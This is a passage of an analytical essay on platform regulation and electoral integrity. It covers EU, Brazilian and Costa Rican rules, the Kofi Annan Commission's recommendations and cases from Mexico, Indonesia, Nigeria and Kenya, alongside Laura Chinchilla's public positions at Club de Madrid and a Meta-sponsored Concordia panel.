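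Separate EU rules on political advertising took full effect in October 2025. Each ad must carry a label naming its sponsor, and the rules restrict the use of personal data to target it. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU, complaining that the rules were unclear or unworkable, and Meta also stopped selling ads on social issues. This resembles over-removal, because the companies dropped a whole category of lawful speech to avoid the cost and risk of complying. A party can still post for free, but a new candidate with few followers has lost a cheap way to reach voters. The Commission hoped that disclosure would make digital campaigning cleaner, but that depended on companies continuing to sell the ads.

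### Brazil and Costa Rica

Brazil's internet law of 2014 generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order. In June 2025 its Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that this protected victims too little. For many kinds of unlawful content, a platform can now be liable if it ignores a complaint. It must also act against some grave content, such as incitement to terrorism, without waiting for a complaint, and is liable for systemic failures to do so. The court was strictest about amplification, and presumes platforms responsible for unlawful content in paid ads or spread artificially by bots.

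A company that becomes liable once it receives a complaint has the same reason to delete doubtful posts as it had under NetzDG. But the Brazilian court made an exception for defamation and other offences against a person's honour, where platforms are still required to remove a post only if a judge orders it. A politician in Chinchilla's position in 2013 would therefore still need a court order to force a platform to remove a post.

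In Costa Rica, the debate has reached the legislature through proposals to protect children. Martínez (2026), in *¿Menores de 14 años sin redes sociales?*, reported that a committee had approved a bill to restrict social media access for children under 14 and place new obligations on technology companies. According to Estrategia & Negocios' *Costa Rica debate edad mínima para redes sociales* (2026), there were two proposals by October 2026, with age limits of 14 and 15, and people were asking whether such a small country could make global companies comply. Chinchilla has apparently taken no public position on either proposal.

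### Too much state control, or too little regulation

Critics of state control argue that regulatory powers outlast the governments that create them. Daphne Keller, an expert on platform liability at Stanford, told Mchangama and Fiss that once companies build filters for one purpose, other governments will demand that they use them to block blasphemy or insults to a king. David Kaye, then the United Nations expert on free expression, recommended that states restrict content only through an independent court. These arguments are strongest against laws that require fast deletion of vaguely defined material. They are weaker against a public archive of ads, which removes nothing, although a hostile government could use the names in it to find the opposition's donors.

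Some defenders of free speech have reconsidered how much regulation platforms need. ARTICLE 19's *Vigilar a los vigilantes* (2023) said the group had previously favoured "minimal regulation", with platforms largely keeping their exemption from liability. Silvio Waisbord doubted that voluntary measures would work, calling corporate self-regulation and digital literacy an "improbable" bet in the title of his essay for *Hacia una Internet libre de censura III*, a collection from the Argentine research centre CELE. Chinchilla had proposed a remedy close to digital literacy in Brazil in 2018.

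Others would object that transparency is too weak, because publishing a lie with its sponsor's name does not stop people from believing it. In 2019 Facebook kept an extensive archive of political ads but exempted politicians from fact-checking, so they could run false ads that anyone could look up. An ad archive would also miss unpaid posts. In the 2016 American campaign, the Russian operation spent a little over 100,000 dollars on Facebook ads, but its free posts, pages and groups reached more than 126 million Americans. The labels for automated accounts in Recommendation 9 might have exposed some of the accounts that spread those posts, but not the ones that people ran by hand.

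## Shared governance by governments, companies and civil society

Neither governments nor platforms can protect elections alone, because a law on political advertising does not cover rumours that people post for free, and a platform cannot make a losing candidate accept the result. In her foreword to the Kofi Annan Commission's report, Chinchilla wrote that platforms, governments, electoral authorities, traditional media and citizens all have "a critical role to play" in strengthening electoral integrity. She called this one of the report's main conclusions.

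The idea resembles multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and experts make rules together. Chinchilla's claim is more modest, because these groups can share the work without sharing the power to make rules. For example, an election authority that warns voters about a false story has a critical role but no say in how Facebook ranks that story.

### What each group would do

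Nine of the Commission's 13 recommendations divide this work among governments, companies and civil society. Chinchilla has apparently not commented on any of them separately. Only a few would need a law or a treaty.

| Recommendation | Who would act | Voluntary or binding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build technical skills and fund groups that defend elections | Governments, international organisations, foundations, civil society | Voluntary |
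| 2. Send security teams to election authorities that ask for help | The United Nations, a regional organisation or a new body | Voluntary |
| 3. Pledge to avoid deceptive campaigning | Candidates, parties and political groups | Voluntary |
| 4. Agree on a convention about foreign involvement in elections | Democratic governments | Binding on countries that join |
| 5. Treat election technology as critical infrastructure | Democratic governments | National law or policy, plus a voluntary international norm |
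| 6. Sign a code of conduct for election equipment | Vendors | Voluntary, but electoral aid depends on it |
| 7. Set standards for campaign consultants | Election specialists and governments | Binding, through certification and bans |
| 10. Teach digital and media literacy | Public authorities | Public policy, with no duty on companies |
| 13. Form a coalition against threats to elections | Platforms | Voluntary |

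Under Recommendation 1, an index would show which elections need the closest monitoring, so that platforms and donors could send staff and money there first. Recommendation 2 would provide a standing team of specialists for emergencies, which an election authority could call in if, for example, hackers attacked its voter register a month before polling day. Recommendation 10 is a long-term measure, through which the Commission wanted citizens to learn to check who is behind a web page and to ask themselves why they are inclined to believe or dismiss a story.

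The convention in Recommendation 4 would have to distinguish foreign interference from legitimate help. American anti-abortion groups aimed political ads at Irish voters before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion. Defenders of Russian interference compare it to Western support for political parties in Africa. The Commission wanted democracies to respond to that comparison by stating which kinds of cross-border support they consider legitimate. The convention would bind Russia only if it joined, and it would limit what its members could do abroad.

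The Commission wrote that some vendors of voting equipment paid kickbacks to officials who bought expensive and insecure machines. Recommendation 6 would put financial pressure on vendors by giving a country electoral assistance only if its vendors had signed a code of conduct. Election specialists, a global network of election monitors and international partners would draft the code, and vendors would not necessarily take part. Two professional associations already had codes of conduct for consultants, but Cambridge Analytica and similar companies had still rebranded and kept operating. Recommendation 7 would therefore regulate consultants by law, with governments certifying them and barring any firm that broke the rules from working on elections.

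Recommendation 13 leaves the most to the companies. They would form a coalition, meet regularly and agree on how to detect disinformation and hate speech and limit their reach, so that a network of fake accounts could not move to YouTube after Facebook closed it down. The Commission modelled this on the platforms' cooperation against terrorism and child exploitation, but the comparison with child exploitation is weak. Images of child abuse are illegal almost everywhere, and software can recognise copies of a known image. The Commission wrote elsewhere in its report that most disinformation mixes truth and falsehood and is hard to define. If one company wrongly classified a true story as disinformation, the others might restrict it too. The Commission did not propose seats in the coalition for election authorities, journalists or civic groups, who might notice such a mistake.

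### Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya

The Commission's best example of shared work was Mexico's 2018 election. The National Electoral Institute signed cooperation agreements with Facebook, Twitter and Google. Facebook added buttons that led users to the institute's website, and Google Maps showed people where to vote. More than 60 organisations joined a fact-checking project, Verificado 2018, which answered 400 inquiries from the public and made 50 videos. The institute's own monitoring system found 217 cases of political disinformation on election day.

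In Indonesia, election authorities, civic groups and news organisations checked 821 pieces of political disinformation around the 2018 and 2019 elections. The police enforced laws against disinformation, and an app let provincial government offices correct false stories as users reported them. Officials therefore helped decide what was true, presumably sometimes in stories about themselves. The Commission praised the Indonesian effort as a model but did not discuss that risk.

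These figures measure activity, not how many voters changed their minds. The 400 answers are few for a country with about 89 million registered voters, although millions of people also visited Verificado's website. The agreements do show that an election authority can get practical help from platforms without a new law, at least in a country as large as Mexico.

In Nigeria, candidates made the main contribution. Violence around the 2011 election had killed more than 800 people. In January 2015, the presidential candidates signed the Abuja Accord, witnessed by Kofi Annan, and promised not to incite religious, tribal or ethnic violence. A National Peace Committee monitored compliance, and the two main contenders renewed the pledge two days before the vote. The Commission called the accord "a clear success" and cited it in support of the campaign pledges in Recommendation 3.

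Kenya relied more on citizens. After the violence that followed its 2007 election, civic groups prepared for the 2013 vote by sending peace messages to 65,000 people and teaching the public to report hate speech. One team of monitors recorded nearly 6,000 instances, more than 80 percent of them on Facebook. The election passed with much less violence, though the new constitution Kenya adopted in 2010 may also have reduced the violence. Neither country's election can be compared with the same election held without a pledge or a peace campaign, so the examples make the Commission's approach plausible but don't show how much of the calm it produced.

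### Chinchilla at the Club de Madrid

Chinchilla was vice-president of the Club de Madrid from 2018 to 2023 and then a board member until she became president, according to Europa Press' *Laura Chinchilla se reúne con la prensa en Madrid* (2026). The Club held its annual Policy Dialogue, on digital technology and democracy, on 21 and 22 October 2019, the month of her "mere platform" essay. It expected about 150 participants, including officials, academics, company staff and civic groups. The programme, Club de Madrid's *Digital Transformation and the Future of Democracy* (2019), lists Chinchilla as a discussant in a session meant to diagnose problems of trust and disinformation. A session on policy responses followed the next day. Her remarks are apparently unpublished. The telecommunications company Telefónica was the main donor, and its chairman was scheduled for the opening panel.

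In January 2026, Chinchilla explained how the Club de Madrid, of which she is president, can have influence without formal power. Former leaders no longer make decisions for their countries, she said in Europa Press' *Chinchilla defiende la "diplomacia en la sombra" del Club de Madrid* (2026), but they do not want to talk for the sake of talking. They use their links with governments and activist groups to affect decisions, which she called a kind of "shadow diplomacy". The Club de Madrid listed the impact of technology on democracy among the topics at her press breakfast that day, but neither the Europa Press interview nor the one that the Chinese news agency Xinhua published in February quotes her on technology.

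She was more specific in June, when Lilienström (2026), in *Laura Chinchilla Miranda, Former President of Costa Rica*, asked about her priorities. She said the world needs "new approaches to protect and finance global public goods" and named digital governance as one of them, along with climate stability, health, and peace and security. She also wanted the United Nations to become more effective on "technological governance" and thought academia and civil society should join the discussion of its future. She did not mention companies there, though her 2020 foreword had listed platforms first.

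A global public good benefits every country, including those that do not pay for it, so each government is tempted to leave the cost to others. Some digital governance fits this description. If one country pays researchers to expose a network of fake accounts, every country the network targets benefits. Rules about content fit less well, because governments disagree about whether a ban on insulting religion, for example, is a benefit or censorship. Chinchilla did not say what she includes in digital governance. For funding, she mentioned Global Public Investment, a proposal under which all countries would contribute to common funds, benefit from them and help decide how to spend them.

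A week later she closed the Club's 2026 Policy Dialogue, where 26 former leaders discussed global public goods. According to Web Release's *Annual Policy Dialogue 2026* (2026), delegates wanted systems that could handle generative artificial intelligence and "powerful, unaccountable non-state actors". That phrase could include technology companies, but it names none, and it comes from the organisers' account. The remarks attributed to Chinchilla were about trust, and she said citizens will keep trusting institutions only if they deliver results. The Club also co-hosted a webinar on artificial intelligence that year. It emphasised "multi-stakeholder engagement", according to Cultural Trends Nigeria's *Regulating AI and Club de Madrid Co-Host Global Webinar* (2026), but Chinchilla is not known to have spoken there.

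In November 2026 Chinchilla took part in a dialogue of Grupo IDEA, a forum of former Spanish and Latin American leaders that is separate from International IDEA. Colon (2026) reported in *Nine Former Ibero-American Leaders Convene in Miami to Discuss Ending Dictatorships* that nine of them met at Miami Dade College on 10 November. According to Pimentel, in *Venezuela, Cuba y Nicaragua y las libertades en la era digital*, the organisers' theme was how to preserve well-being without sacrificing freedom, including freedom in the digital age. Chinchilla's own message was narrower. Cabrera reported in *Chinchilla ve un régimen cubano “agónico” y pide sostener la presión* that she urged young people to tell truthful information from authoritarian propaganda. This is close to the remedy she had proposed in Brazil in 2018, and it leaves the task to citizens.

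### The Concordia panel and Meta

Companies can bring sponsorship to shared forums and may gain speaking places, as a 2023 session on Latin America's overlapping crises illustrates. The session was held by Concordia, an organisation that brings politicians and businesses together and whose Leadership Council Chinchilla co-chaired. Concordia's *Polycrisis* names Meta as "Principal Programming Sponsor" and lists Chinchilla and two Meta vice-presidents, Brent Harris and Pedro Less, as the three speakers. It lists no regulator, researcher or civic group.

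According to Concordia's summary, governments and others used chatbots on Meta's platforms to coordinate vaccination during the pandemic, and a partnership between Meta and the Organization of American States would train thousands of people in virtual and augmented reality. A company that reaches most of a country's population can spread public information faster than a ministry can build its own service.

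The summary also acknowledged "the concentration of decision making in the hands of a few tech CEOs" as a problem and proposed bringing in outside experts and independent oversight boards. Meta, the sponsor, had already set up such a board in 2020. That board can overrule the company on individual posts but can only advise it on general policy. The proposal left Meta in control of how its software ranks posts. The summary also called for updated laws without saying whether they should be stricter.

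None of this shows that Meta dictated the conclusions or changed Chinchilla's mind. Concordia did not attribute the conclusions to individual speakers, and the one remark it quotes from her is about dealing with many crises at once. A sponsor can still have influence, since a discussion between a former president and two company executives is unlikely to focus on fines or compulsory access to data. The Kofi Annan Commission also took money from platforms, yet it recommended both. Unlike the panel, it had a year to work, its own researchers and members who expected to disagree.

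### Promises that nobody enforces

The Commission's own findings support the objection that shared governance binds nobody. It wrote that platforms had often failed to deliver the data they had promised to independent researchers. After the Russian operation of 2016, platforms began checking the addresses of people who bought political ads in the United States, but the Commission found that their measures had not stopped foreign ads aimed at other countries. A company can sign a promise to gain goodwill and then assign its staff to other work. When several groups share a task, each can also blame the others if the task fails.

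Chinchilla could reply that a role in governance need not be optional, since her list includes governments, which can legislate. The Commission wanted laws on consultants, advertising and data as well as voluntary steps. Voluntary steps can also come sooner than laws, as the Mexican agreements did, and some would reinforce each other. For example, a platform that followed Recommendation 11 would not sell ads to a candidate who refused the pledge in Recommendation 3, although the platform could decide not to follow Recommendation 11.

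Serving leaders can go further than a forum of former leaders. In an April 2026 speech, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said his government was promoting laws to hold platforms "and their executives" accountable (Sánchez, 2026). Chinchilla has apparently not said whether she supports making executives personally liable.

### Who writes the rules

Companies understand how their systems work far better than anyone else does, so a government that shares rule-making with them may end up adopting their view of what is feasible. The Commission saw this danger in political advertising. It noted that the platforms had asked legislators for direction, and agreed that profit-seeking companies should not make decisions so central to democracy. But a company may also ask for a law because it expects to help write it, or because the law will be harder for smaller competitors to follow.

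One possible reply is that companies can give evidence without taking part in decisions. A regulator can ask a company's engineers how to build an ad archive without giving them a vote on whether to require one. Compulsory access to data under Recommendation 9 would let officials check the engineers' answers. Chinchilla has not publicly drawn this distinction. At the Inter American Press Association's meeting in April 2025, she said that institutions gain legitimacy when people take part in decisions and hold institutions accountable. She was speaking of democratic institutions in general, but the same reasoning would favour giving citizens and civic groups more weight in such forums than the Concordia panel gave them.

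### Countries with little bargaining power

Mexico could expect an answer from Facebook because it has tens of millions of voters, but a small country may not get one. International forums do not necessarily correct this imbalance. Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025) cites a UN report which found that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international AI governance initiatives, while seven developed countries belonged to all of them. Those initiatives are not specifically about social media, but small states are short of officials and influence in both areas.

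The Commission's focus on the Global South partly answers this objection. It said platforms must enforce the same moderation standards everywhere and respond especially quickly where ethnic conflict is likely. The vulnerability index would direct help based on risk instead of market size, and the emergency teams would serve authorities that cannot afford their own specialists. Other proposals might hurt poorer countries. If a vendor refused to sign the code in Recommendation 6, the country using its machines would lose electoral assistance and might not be able to afford replacements.

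Chinchilla told Xinhua in *Entrevista* (2026) that small and medium-sized economies will suffer most if the world fragments, and that countries of the Global South should coordinate their policies. She was talking about international cooperation in general and did not mention platforms. Applied to platforms, her advice might mean that Central American governments adopt one set of rules for political ads, so that a company faces a market of some 50 million people instead of Costa Rica's five million. The governments would first have to agree on the rules, and some might want powers to silence critics, which Costa Rica should refuse.
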